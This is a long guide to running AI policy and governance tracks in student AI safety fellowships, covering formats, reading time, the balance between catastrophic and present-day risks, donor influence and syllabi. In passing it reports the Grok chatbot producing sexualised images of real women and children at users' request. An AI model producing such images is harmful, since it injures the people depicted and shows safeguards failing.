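# AI governance and policy tracks in student-run AI safety fellowships

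## What a governance track is and which form to choose

AI safety is the study of how to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, either through misuse or by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Students at many universities have formed groups to learn about it, and newcomers usually start with a reading and discussion programme of six to eight weekly meetings. Many groups run both a technical programme and a governance track. The technical programme covers how AI models work, how they go wrong and how researchers try to make them safer. The governance track covers AI policy, law and institutions. Its participants discuss questions such as who should pay when an AI system causes damage, whether governments should limit sales of advanced chips abroad, and what duties a law should place on developers. Groups often advertise the governance track as a policy fellowship.

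In a student group, a "fellowship" is a weekly reading and discussion group that people apply to join. Fellows meet with the same handful of people each week, called a cohort, and a student or professional, called the facilitator, leads the discussion. They get no pay and no research post. The word tends to mislead outsiders because a fellowship at a research organisation is normally a post. For instance, people who join GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* work at the Centre for the Governance of AI on projects of their own choosing.

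The difference between the two tracks is clearest at Harvard, where one group runs both and explains how they differ. The AI Safety Student Team (AISST, formerly HAIST) expects participants in its *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* to know the basics of machine learning already. They often read research papers on particular parts of the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to do what people intend, and they leave aside the implications for governance. AISST's *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship* covers questions such as how liability rules could push companies towards responsible development, how well American export controls on chips have worked, and how far the United States should compete or coordinate with China. AISST does not require previous policy work, though it helps an applicant, and past fellows have come from law, public policy and political science as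 well as technical subjects. A student may take both programmes. Columbia University's group, CAIAC, has the same arrangement and requires basic machine learning only for its *Technical Fellowship*.

Governance tracks used to be rare. In 2022, by one organiser's rough count, 16 university groups ran substantial AI safety activities, and only a handful of groups offered anything on governance. Two years later *AI Safety University Organizing*, a guide that pools the opinions of organisers from 13 groups, put the number of AI safety groups at about 70. Much of their support now comes from Kairos, a nonprofit that started in mid-2024. Its Pathfinder Fellowship gives funding and a mentor to students who organise AI safety or AI policy groups. Pathfinder has grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100, according to Kairos (2026), which has also raised $50 million for two years of work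 across all its programmes. The count of organisers can include those from purely technical groups, so it doesn't show how many governance tracks exist.

For someone starting a track, Pathfinder is useful mainly for its money and advice. When Kairos took over the funding of student groups from the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2025, it offered each group $500 to start with, then longer-term funding based on a budget the organisers draft with their mentor. Meals and room bookings count as expenses.

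### Four forms

Groups have included governance in their programmes in four main ways: a separate fellowship, a single week in the technical course, a curriculum that mixes both subjects, and an open reading group.

A separate fellowship is the most ambitious form. AISST's runs for eight weeks, with one two-hour meeting a week, lunch or dinner provided, and no work between meetings. CAIAC's *Policy Fellowship* at Columbia follows almost the same plan. In Britain, Nottingham's group offers parallel technical and governance fellowships, and NAISI's *Nottingham's Student-Run AI Safety Group* names a separate organiser for each. One advantage of this form is that sixteen hours of meetings leave time for several subjects. Another is that a law student who has never studied neural networks can apply without feeling that the programme is meant for someone else. The group can also choose facilitators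 who know the subject, and Columbia's have academic or professional experience in AI policy.

The drawback of a separate fellowship is that it needs many facilitators. AISST has had more than 100 applicants and accepted about half. Fifty fellows in cohorts of six to eight would make seven to nine cohorts, each of which needs a leader and a room every week. Even one cohort costs money. Lucy and Josh report in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* that the group they founded at the University of British Columbia (UBC) paid 10 to 13 Canadian dollars per person for a basic dinner. At that price, feeding seven fellows and a facilitator once a week for eight weeks would take 64 dinners and cost roughly 640 to 830 Canadian dollars.

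Adding a single governance week to an introductory course takes almost no extra work. MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), the student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs an eight-week introductory course. The summer 2026 edition, MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), spends six weeks on forecasts, misalignment, threats and technical remedies, then covers governance in week seven and careers in week eight. The organisers need no second round of applications and no new facilitators, and they reach students who would not have signed up for a policy programme.

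However, that one meeting covers a lot, and fellows who miss it get no other session on governance. MAIA's *Week 7* covers liability law, export controls, a survey of regulatory tools, and compute governance (steering AI by controlling the chips and data centres it needs). Fellows get five core readings and two optional lists with another 28 titles. The texts on the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and international agreements are in the optional lists. By the end of the meeting, fellows should be able to weigh negligence against strict liability, explain compute governance and its limits, and assess whether export controls have worked. That seems optimistic, given that MAIA chooses facilitators for their experience in AI safety research.

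MAIA can accept this because MIT students can join the policy fellowship at nearby Harvard, which MAIA advertises next to its own course on its *Get Involved* page. A group without a similar program nearby would have to send students interested in policy elsewhere, most plausibly to an online course.

A combined curriculum is a compromise for student groups that can fill one programme but not two. At the University of Southern California, AI Safety USC put alignment and governance into one syllabus for groups of five to ten people, who meet for one or two hours a week to read, discuss or both. It was intended for students of mathematics, computer science, neuroscience, philosophy, law and policy. A combined programme needs only one round of recruitment, and future lawyers and engineers hear each other's questions. However, the organisers tell applicants that people who already know one half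 may find the other half less interesting. The facilitator also has to be competent in both subjects, and governance gets only four meetings if it takes up half of an eight-week course.

UBC's group ran a drop-in reading group because Lucy and Josh had nobody to lead a structured governance course like those from BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit whose free online courses many groups adapt. The reading group met weekly to discuss AI policy, and anyone could come without applying or committing to return. In the first semester, participants discussed the California governor's veto of an AI safety bill, the EU's AI Act and Canada's proposed AI and Data Act. In the second, they discussed China, antitrust and the American AI Action Plan. About five people came to each session.

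This form is appealing because it can begin next week and follow current events. Its facilitators often chose topics they wanted to learn about anyway, which Lucy and Josh recommend as a way for organisers to keep up their own education. But choosing readings and writing a session plan took two to four hours every week, which with five attendees is 24 to 48 minutes of preparation for each. The group's technical programme, by contrast, worked from an existing online textbook and filled four cohorts in its first term. Because anyone can drop in, facilitators can also never assume that attendees have read last week's text, so each session has to start from scratch. Lucy and Josh advise running something that asks for more commitment, if the group can manage it. Facilitators' time was scarce at UBC, so a syllabus borrowed from another university would probably have served the group better than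 a fresh plan each week.

A few students go further and start a group only for policy. *Reflections on building an AI policy student group* is the founder's account of the AI Policy Accelerator at George Washington University, which ran lectures, workshops, site visits and a writing fellowship in its first semester. Site visits are easy to arrange in Washington, but for most campuses the realistic choice is among the four forms above.

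### Reading in the meeting or before it

Whichever form a group picks, it has to decide whether people read at home, as in a typical seminar, or during meetings (in-session reading). According to *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team*, HAIST's meetings never had assigned readings, and members spent about half of each meeting reading silently together. HAIST and MAIA later rebuilt an existing alignment course around in-session reading, with eight two-hour meetings and all the reading done in them. The Harvard and Columbia policy fellowships now use this format.

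The two organisers behind the rebuilt course (Sam and Xander in *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups*) thought it worked better than the take-home version HAIST had used in spring 2022. Participants at Harvard rated the programme 8.6 out of 10, but this is weak evidence for the reading format. About 40 per cent of participants had left by the end, only about 65 per cent of those asked answered the final survey, and the organisers also credited good facilitators, selective admission and smooth logistics.

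At a 2024 workshop, nine other organisers also agreed that participants should do the readings in the session, and two disagreed. *AI Safety University Organizing* adds that a large share of groups, perhaps most, were not doing this. The organisers favoured reading in the session because many participants do not read thoroughly at home, and because people discuss a text better when everyone has just finished it. They also advised printing the readings, because paper is easier to annotate and avoids the distraction of other browser tabs.

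Georgia Tech is the most recent case. Yixiong and Parv write in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* that its introductory technical fellowship met for 90 minutes a week over six weeks in 2024–25. The next year's organisers reported that their fellowships, by then one technical and one on policy, often suffered because people had not done the required readings. Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative is now considering moving the reading back into the session and making each session longer. The extra time would help because reading for half of a 90-minute session would leave only 45 minutes for discussion.

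An organiser at the University of Buenos Aires, commenting on the 2024 guide, wrote that most participants there did read before class but almost nobody did the exercises. They responded by splitting participants into two groups at the start, with open questions for those who had prepared and a short summary for those who had not.

In-session reading has drawbacks, some of which its supporters admit. People read at different speeds, so someone is always waiting or behind. Sam's answer was a guide for facilitators with suggested discussion times and a list of what to drop if time ran out. Facilitators sometimes have to cut off a good discussion to start the next text, and the group covers less material. It is also unclear whether silent reading works on a video call, which Sam and Xander had not tried. AISST's *Summer AI Safety Intro Fellowships in Boston and Online* explains that in 2025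 the in-person cohorts read during their two-hour meetings, while online cohorts read for about an hour before a one-hour meeting. Both formats ask for two hours a week, but only the in-person facilitator knows that people did the reading.

This evidence comes from organisers' judgement, not from a comparison of similar cohorts under the two systems. Still, most of the accounts favour in-session reading, and the problem they describe is serious, since a discussion is very hard to rescue when participants haven't read the text. In-session reading is therefore the safer default for a first run. A cohort of law students who already read a hundred pages a week might reasonably ask to read before the session instead, and a facilitator could agree.

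### What fits into sixteen hours

An eight-week track with one two-hour meeting a week takes sixteen hours. Brown University's group promises its policy fellows no work outside the meetings and plans about one hour of reading and one of discussion for each meeting (BAIST, 2026). If other groups divide the time the same way, an eight-week track includes about eight hours of reading. By comparison, BlueDot's 2026 *Frontier AI Governance* course takes around 40 hours, with six units that each have four to five hours of readings and exercises followed by a two-hour discussion.

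| Programme | Meetings | Reading | Discussion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISST and CAIAC policy fellowships | 8 of 2 hours | about 8 hours, in the meeting | about 8 hours | 16 hours |
| BAIST policy fellowship, spring 2026 | 9 of 2 hours | about 9 hours, in the meeting | about 9 hours | 18 hours |
| AISST policy fellowship online, summer 2025 | 7 of 1 hour | about 7 hours, beforehand | 7 hours | about 14 hours |
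| BlueDot, 2026 | 6 of 2 hours | 24 to 30 hours with exercises, beforehand | 12 hours | 36 to 42 hours |

A sixteen-hour track has two thirds of BlueDot's discussion time, but only a quarter to a third of its time for reading and exercises. An organiser who only slightly trims a BlueDot reading list will run out of time in the first week.

The first way to shorten the reading is to assign excerpts instead of whole documents. The draft syllabus that AISST (2025) published for its summer policy fellowship, for example, gives minutes or page ranges beside many of the titles. Week one consists of the first twelve and a half minutes of a video on neural networks, the executive summary of a paper on national security strategy (five minutes), a magazine article (eight minutes) and selected sections of a long report on whether AI training can keep growing until 2030 (twenty minutes). The total is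 about 45 minutes, which leaves extra time for slow readers.

Week two of the same syllabus leaves no margin. AISST estimates 40 minutes for three of the readings but gives no time for the fourth, 24 pages of extracts from the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. At two minutes a page, the pace AISST assumed for another paper that week, the extracts take 48 minutes, which brings the evening's reading to almost an hour and a half. An organiser should time every reading, and 45 minutes of reading per meeting looks like a sensible limit.

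Sixteen hours also leave no room for written work, such as the exercises included in BlueDot's hours, so it has to be cut or done outside the meetings. The same is true of projects. UBC's next organisers intend to add a project to each of their programmes, such as a blog post for governance students. That would end the promise of no homework, which is a large part of why these fellowships are easy to join during term.

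Finally, the track should limit its number of subjects. If it has eight meetings, with the first on how AI works and the last on careers or current work, six remain. Brown's programme, with nine sessions, gives one to compute governance, one to American policy and one to the EU and China together. A shorter programme has to be more selective, though it is tempting to include more. The *Winter 2026 AI Governance Fellowship*, run by the AI Safety & Governance student group at Northwestern, had four or five Thursday evenings of 60 to 90 minutes, or at most seven and a half hours. It had more announced topics than evenings: the main actors in AI governance, international policy, warfare, AI-assisted coups, copyright, and regulation in the United States, China and the EU. It is better to cover one subject per meeting and put the rest in an optional list like MAIA's.

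### Choosing a form

A shortage of facilitators rules out more forms than a shortage of applicants does, so facilitators are the first thing to count. Each cohort needs someone who is free every week of the programme and knows enough about policy to lead a discussion. Fellows at Georgia Tech told Yixiong and Parv that the most useful traits in a facilitator were knowledge of AI safety and friendliness, and the two organisers think a stipend is worth paying if it attracts someone qualified.

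A group with nobody who fits that description should include one governance week in its technical course and send its keenest policy students to BlueDot, whose course is free and requires no technical qualifications. A group with one such person can run one cohort of a separate fellowship, using a syllabus that another university has published. A group with two or more can run several cohorts or have two facilitators share a larger one, as at MIT, where two facilitators lead a section of about ten fellows.

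The cohort's size then depends on the number of applicants. Georgia Tech's organisers find that five or six people work best, and because some always leave, they suggest starting a policy cohort with six to eight. A group that cannot find six people willing to commit to eight weeks of policy should include the technical applicants and teach a combined curriculum. If far more than eight people apply and there is only one facilitator, selecting among them is better than running a larger cohort. These numbers are organisers' rules of thumb, and a group should adjust them after its first term.

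A clear aim can matter more than the head count. If the group wants to help students decide whether to work in AI policy, even sixteen hours is not much time, and a separate fellowship with one small cohort will do more than a governance week for forty people. If the group mainly trains future machine learning researchers and wants them to know what governments can and cannot do, the single week is enough. The drop-in group is a poor introduction, but it could suit people who already share the background from a fellowship and want to read the latest bill together.

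## Balancing catastrophic risk and present-day regulation

After choosing a format, organisers have to decide which harms the track will cover. Some tracks concentrate on catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Others concentrate on present-day regulation, meaning law and policy on existing harms such as discrimination, surveillance, copyright disputes and deepfakes. Most include some of each, but sixteen hours of meetings leave little time for both.

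Organizers should decide how to balance catastrophic risk and present-day regulation before they advertise the fellowship, because students apply based on a poster and a paragraph on a web page. Someone who signed up to talk about facial recognition will feel misled by six weeks on bioweapons and chip exports. The choice also affects who can facilitate, because a law student who knows discrimination law well may know nothing about limits on the computing power used to train AI.

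Organisers shouldn't assume that applicants arrive worried about extinction, either. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two polls in which people responded to the same statement, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July 2023, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed, compared with about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The dates and the people differ, so the gap may mean little, but 40 per cent is low for a campus with one of the best-known AI safety groups.

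### What happened at UBC

The clearest account of a group getting this balance wrong comes from Lucy and Josh, the founders of UBC's group. Their leadership team's worries ranged from extinction to autonomous warfare to deepfakes, so they defined AI safety broadly enough to include all of them, while emphasizing catastrophic risks. This worked for recruitment, with more than 50 people coming to the launch event when the founders had hoped to get one to three students excited about the subject. They attributed some of the interest to a socially liberal campus where many students care about bias, discrimination and fairness.

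Most of the members who joined cared mainly about present-day harms, so those focused on extinction were repeatedly in the minority. The majority wanted the group to spend more time on present-day risks, which the founders had never intended. Lucy and Josh call the result a "tug-of-war". They later narrowed their programmes to extreme risks, and they aren't sure how well members took it. They advise new organisers to decide first which risks the group will focus on. If they choose catastrophic risk, Lucy and Josh suggest starting small and making that focus part of the group's culture before expanding.

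This is the impression of the founders, who were on one side of the dispute. A member who came to talk about deepfakes might say that the organisers changed the subject that year. The advice to settle the focus early still holds up, because both sides would have been better off knowing what the focus was. The advice to start with a small group of like-minded people is riskier, since it invites the complaint, discussed below, that these clubs pass on one viewpoint.

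Later events suggest that the policy readings stayed focused on present-day issues. One UBC AI Safety session, *Grok's Failures and Regulating AI-Generated Harm*, dealt with a scandal that began in late December 2025, when the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real women and children at users' request. Another, *Shaping & Diffusing AI Norms*, covered how safety rules spread through schools and government bodies, and whose perspectives they leave out. The event pages record 14 and 11 people, compared with about five a week under the founders, though guest speakers may explain the difference. Research on controlling and overseeing advanced models went to a separate technical group, which drew 15 people to the first meeting listed in UBC AI Safety's *F2025* (2025). Splitting the subjects probably reduces friction, but policy students may never hear the case for worrying about catastrophe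 as a result.

### Where existing programmes sit

Brown University's group changed the emphasis of its policy programme within a year. In autumn 2025, the Brown AI Safety Team (2025) offered a programme focused on safety and preventing catastrophic risk, and wanted fellows to leave with the knowledge to begin a career in AI safety. In spring 2026, the team described the programme in terms of safety, regulation and current geopolitics. The team hoped the programme would help fellows develop "a critical perspective" and would be useful for whatever career they chose after Brown.

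| Session | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Foundations | Foundations |
| 1 | Introduction to machine learning | Frameworks in AI governance |
| 2 | Risks from advanced AI systems | Auditing and evaluations |
| 3 | Safety standards and regulations | Compute governance |
| 4 | The AI policy toolkit | American AI policy |
| 5 | Compute governance | AI governance in the EU and China |
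| 6 | Regulation in the US and abroad | The Middle East and North Africa |
| 7 | Other proposals and careers | A guest topic |
| 8 | (none) | Current work in AI safety |

Brown dropped its session on risks from advanced AI and expanded national and regional policy from one evening to three. Neither version has an evening on discrimination, copyright or surveillance, so the focus moved from why AI might be catastrophic towards who governs it, rather than towards present-day harms. Session titles are thin evidence, though, and the organisers marked the spring page as heavily under construction.

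Students at Northwestern have run programmes with both kinds of emphasis. The *Spring 2025 AI Safety Fellowship* (2025) concentrated on catastrophic risks because its organisers considered them "neglected relative to their scale". The winter 2026 governance fellowship from the AI Safety & Governance student group drew instead on recent legislation and current political debates, and covered copyright and warfare as well as AI-assisted coups. The difference may reflect the intended participants rather than a change of mind. The 2025 programme was mostly technical and meant to prepare people for research and engineering internships, and the organisers may have thought that policy students wanted something else.

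The AI Governance Reading Group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign focuses on present-day issues. Its members meet every two weeks to discuss algorithmic accountability, data justice, surveillance and AI policy, and they need no technical or policy experience to join. The group also invites speakers from outside the AI safety world. In summer 2025 it listed Chinasa Okolo of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Lav Varshney, a professor at Illinois (AI Governance Reading Group, 2025).

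The Toronto AI Safety Student Initiative tells students in the first sentence of its description that it works on long-term risks from advanced AI, such as the use of AI to make bioweapons. Harvard's group was equally direct when it was called HAIST and described its work as research on catastrophic risks, although its policy fellowship now also covers matters such as mandatory disclosure by AI companies.

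### The case for each focus

The argument for focusing on catastrophic risk rests on scale and neglect. Even a small probability of an outcome that could kill billions of people matters a great deal, and if few people work on preventing it, one more student makes a larger difference than in a crowded field. In *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (Anchorage Daily News, 2023, reprinted from the Washington Post), Mike Levine, a spokesperson for the foundation Open Philanthropy, said that these risks got too little attention partly because people saw them as speculative, and compared them to pandemics before the coronavirus.

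Whether a topic is neglected depends on the time and place, and an organiser can check. A university with a law school may already teach privacy and discrimination law. If it does, and nobody on campus teaches catastrophic risk, a student group adds more by covering catastrophic risk. If the computer science department has started a course on alignment and nobody studies algorithmic discrimination, the group adds more by covering algorithmic discrimination.

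Expert opinion doesn't settle how to balance catastrophic risk and present-day regulation. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a survey of 272 specialists, who were asked to pick the three areas of AI risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Only 26.8 per cent picked the most common answer, weapons and cyberattacks. Next came the centralisation of power (23.5 per cent), disinformation (22.1 per cent), and loss of a shared reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6 per cent each). These five areas include both catastrophic and present-day concerns.

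Supporters of a present-day focus argue that existing harms can be studied. Fellows can read a court ruling about a biased algorithm, look at what went wrong and ask whether the remedy worked, which they can't do with a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Existing harms also already have victims. Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's team on ethical AI, told the Post that the conversation had been "hijacked". She and other critics point to racist algorithms that help decide who gets a mortgage, and to models built on artists' work without payment. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds a complaint from the global South, where misinformation campaigns, in Kenya for example, did damage before today's language models existed. On this view, wealthy people in the North put their own future suffering ahead of other people's actual suffering.

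A further argument concerns democratic legitimacy. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes a close-knit community that makes forecasts, debates them on its own web forums, funds prizes for its own questions and then carries the results into companies and governments. If a few people's forecasts set the agenda, those who already live with AI's effects have little say in it. This is a fair objection to how the agenda came about, but it is weaker as an argument about what voters want, because 70 per cent of respondents in the 2023 poll agreed with the sentence about extinction.

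A present-day focus may also reach more people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and concluded that people become more concerned about AI when they hear about nearby harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They were looking for ways to mobilise the public, which is a different task from teaching sixteen hours of policy. An organiser who advertised with job losses and then taught loss of control would repeat the problem at UBC.

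Many people in the field think the choice between catastrophic risk and present-day regulation matters less than it seems, because the same policy tools serve both purposes. Levine, for example, argued that racist algorithms and rogue AI share a root cause in systems that don't behave as their programmers intended. That explains some cases, but not surveillance or training on artists' work without permission, where the system does what its owner wants.

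Audits are a better test of the shared-tools claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes outside inspections of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. The paper reviewed the 300 latest entries in a public database of AI incidents and found that its risk categories covered all of them except those that didn't cause very significant harm and those that involved non-frontier systems, such as self-driving cars. A bank's system for scoring mortgage applicants isn't a general-purpose model either, so these audits would miss the kind of case that Gebru and others complain about.

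Incident reporting has a similar difficulty. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that organisations differ in how they define, categorise, monitor and report incidents. Two fellows could both support mandatory reporting while one is thinking of near misses in a laboratory and the other of wrongful arrests.

The research literature shows the same overlap and difference. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. Researchers in both fields worry about transparency, unreliable tests and weak governance. But ethics researchers mostly see governance as a way to assign liability and accountability, while safety researchers more often want it to keep systems technically reliable. One person sorted the papers by title and abstract, so the finer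 distinctions are tentative. The overlap is large enough for a teacher to run a joint session on audits or liability, provided it includes one case from each field.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics often go further and say that focusing on extinction does damage by drawing attention away from harms that already exist. A 2023 Nature editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers, told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Britain's House of Lords likewise warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from nearer problems.

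Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious those harms would be.

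The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 increase was statistically doubtful. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

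One result weakly supported the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After adjustment, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect) was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. But the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so a few near misses were likely by chance. In the larger third experiment, the difference was small, in the opposite direction, and well within the range of chance.

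Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically come at the expense of present ones, and Gilardi said the debate shouldn't be "either-or". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, written in reply, accepts the finding and treats it as typical, since people who worry about one danger from AI tend to worry about others. The reply, by someone who takes existential risk seriously, objects only to Hoes's phrase "sci-fi doom" for that risk.

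The experiments are good evidence of what individuals worry about just after reading five headlines. Critics such as Gebru, however, object mainly to how newspapers, donors and governments use their limited space, money and time. Surveys of individual concern cannot show whether a legislature that held hearings on extinction would otherwise have held them on mortgage algorithms.

Fellows can care about both kinds of harm, but a syllabus, like a legislature's agenda, has limited time, and an evening spent on AI-assisted coups can't also be spent on copyright. Organisers can cite Hoes and Gilardi's survey result to tell applicants that learning about catastrophic risk is unlikely to make them care less about discrimination, but the result doesn't show that a track loses nothing by having no session on discrimination.

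### Donors and the charge of a single viewpoint

Much of the money for campus AI safety groups comes from donors connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money or effort. Critics say that the groups pass on the donors' view of AI. By July 2023, when the Post article appeared, Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had spent nearly half a billion dollars on bringing people into the field. Its university fellowship could pay undergraduate leaders up to $80,000 a year, with up to $100,000 more for their group's expenses. Shazeda Ahmed, then a researcher at Princeton, told the newspaper that the movement had influenced AI culture through social structures built around exchanging ideas, and that student leaders had a glut of donor-funded resources. Ahmed developed this argument more fully in an academic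 talk on the field's "epistemic culture" at Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP.

The accusation also comes from the political right. Fortune (2025) reported in November that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to Donald Trump, blamed public distrust of AI on a billion-dollar "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective-altruist donors. Gebru wants more regulation of existing AI and Sacks wants less regulation altogether, so a group can't satisfy both by moving its syllabus in one direction.

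The sums for students look smaller now. When Kairos took over this funding, it promised to keep support for groups at a similar level, but it mentioned personal stipends only for selected graduate organisers. The original source of the money is largely the same. Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project* records a grant of $886,285 to Kairos in October 2024 from Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. One of the foundation's staff writes in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that it has funded both university groups and BlueDot Impact. The same donor may therefore have helped to pay for a cohort's dinner, its organiser's mentor and the online course its reading list is based on.

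Some students in these networks have felt pressured. *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026), an article in the University of Pennsylvania student magazine *34th Street*, quotes Crystal Lin, a former co-president of the effective altruism club at the University of Toronto. Lin found the mentors who came with the club's grant "proselytize-y", and left the post because of "how instrumental I felt". Hazem Hassan, who revived the club at Penn, openly describes running one as a way to multiply one's own impact by persuading others, and also hopes that members will have fun. Both led effective altruism clubs, which have a more openly moral purpose than a policy fellowship, but organizers of either can be tempted to judge success by how many people they persuade.

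Organisers at AI safety groups have tended to answer that the concern is understandable and the risk is real. Gabriel Mukobi, who started Stanford's group, gave the Post that answer when told that some people found the movement cultish. His launch plan is harder to defend. To protect the group's reputation, he proposed focusing on students and not approaching "unaligned AI professors", who were the people on campus best able to correct students' mistakes.

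There is plenty of evidence about the funding but very little about its effect on what fellows believe. The evidence from UBC is mixed. Open Philanthropy supported the group, which spent most of the money on food, and members who ate the dinners kept arguing for a focus on present-day harms. But the founders got the idea for the group at an expenses-paid Global Challenges Project workshop, where students discuss existential risk, and they later steered the programmes back towards extreme risks. The donors' priorities seem to have influenced the people who chose the topics more than those who attended.

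Fellowships can therefore best guard against a single viewpoint through the reading list. In the draft syllabus that BASIS, the Berkeley group, adapted from Harvard's, the core readings for the first three meetings include nothing by Gebru, Ahmed or the other critics named here. The core readings should include critics' own writing, because few fellows open the optional list and a facilitator's summary of an opponent is rarely as good as the original. Hoes and Gilardi cite a short magazine essay in which Hanna and Bender argue for attending to real harms over "end-of-humanity hype". Fellows could have a good debate after reading it alongside Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

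Groups should also disclose who funds them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* criticises the field's dependence on a tight circle of donors, and mentions in the same passage that the largest donor is also Transformer's main funder. A student group could use two sentences at the top of the syllabus to name the course its readings came from and whoever funds its meals. Disclosure won't balance a one-sided reading list, but it helps fellows judge the list for themselves.

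### Three workable designs

A group that wants to prepare people for work on catastrophic risk should say so in the first line of its advertisement, as Toronto's does. Its sessions can then cover misuse, loss of control and the rules for frontier developers, with one early session on whether this focus is justified. Present-day cases still help as illustrations. This design is going wrong if everyone agrees by the third week, if the facilitator keeps postponing questions about discrimination, or if nearly all the applicants already belong to the effective altruism club. A drop in attendance after the first session on risk suggests that the advertisement wasn't clear enough.

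A mixed track suits a campus where students want both subjects and the organisers are willing to teach both. Alternating between them, with bioweapons one week and copyright the next, is the sort of arrangement Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call "compartmentalized coexistence", in which two camps share a venue but don't engage with each other's arguments. They prefer that people work on a common problem and keep their disagreements explicit, and *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) similarly calls for shared research programmes.

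A fellowship could cover both concerns in an evening on models that anyone can download, with one reading on accountability and another on misuse. The Grok scandal would also work as a topic, because it harmed real people and exposed a failure of safeguards that also matters for more dangerous requests. If attendance rises and falls with the topic, that is a sign that the track has split in two. Another sign is that the same side always loses its evening when a holiday interrupts the schedule.

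In the remaining design, each meeting applies one policy tool, such as audits, incident reporting or liability, to one catastrophic case and one present-day case. Fellows might discuss who should be allowed to inspect a frontier model before release, and then who should inspect a bank's mortgage algorithm. This is probably the best choice for a first cohort of law and policy students, because they can contribute from the first meeting without having to agree about extinction risk.

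Organising a track by policy tools can hide its focus. Export controls and compute governance have little to do with discrimination, so a track with two evenings on chips and none on civil rights law leans towards catastrophic risk, whatever its title. Organisers should count the cases as well as the tools. If fellows can explain how an audit works but can't name a harm it would have prevented, the facilitator should start the next meeting with the case and then introduce the tool.

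## Building the reading list

Once organisers know what the track is for, they have to choose texts for each meeting, and they rarely start from scratch. Several of the public syllabi are based on one online course, some by way of Harvard, and they copy closely enough that the shared readings can be counted.

### Where the lists come from

Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI compiled an early syllabus, with two or three readings on each of nine topics. An effective altruism group in Oxford used it for a weekly reading group. Participants read for about two hours before an hour-long call, and about five people came nearly every week. The organiser, who was new to the subject, thought much of the group's value came from having a syllabus by someone who understood the field.

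The 2021 post *AI Governance Course* announced a larger programme, AI Governance Fundamentals. The 11-week online course took two to four hours a week and included guest speakers, eight weeks of readings and discussions, and a four-week project. BlueDot Impact later ran the course. By October 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports student groups, was listing the governance curriculum among its resources.

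*AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)* (2023) is one participant's copy of what BlueDot assigned that year. It has 40 core items over eight weeks, with 60 to 100 minutes of material a week and 695 minutes in all. The course began with machine learning, then covered catastrophic risks, safety standards, limits on the spread of the technology and international agreements, and ended with careers. BlueDot wrote ten of the items itself.

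AISST cut this down to fit inside a two-hour meeting. An older version of its syllabus, probably for spring 2024, gives page ranges and reading times throughout, with about 57 minutes of reading in the first week, 52 in the second and 70 in the third. Four of the ten entries in those weeks are also in BlueDot's 2023 list. The organisers of BASIS at Berkeley tell applicants that they adopted Harvard's curriculum for autumn 2025 and added some material of their own.

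The table compares the core readings for the first two weeks. A dash means that the item is absent from those weeks.

| Reading | BlueDot, 2023 | AISST, older list | AISST, summer 2025 | BASIS, autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Week 1** | | | | |
| 3Blue1Brown, video on neural networks | listed | 12.5 min | 12.5 min | 12.5 min |
| Buchanan, *The AI Triad* | listed | 21 min | 5 min | 21 min |
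| Ngo, *Visualizing the deep learning revolution* | listed | 15 min | – | 15 min |
| Henshall, four charts on AI progress | – | 8 min | 8 min | 8 min |
| Sevilla and colleagues, on scaling to 2030 | – | – | 20 min | – |
| **Week 2** | | | | |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, first extract | – | 12 min | – | 12 min |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, second extract | – | 10 min | 10 min | 10 min |
| Chan and colleagues, on agentic systems | – | 10 min | 10 min | 10 min |
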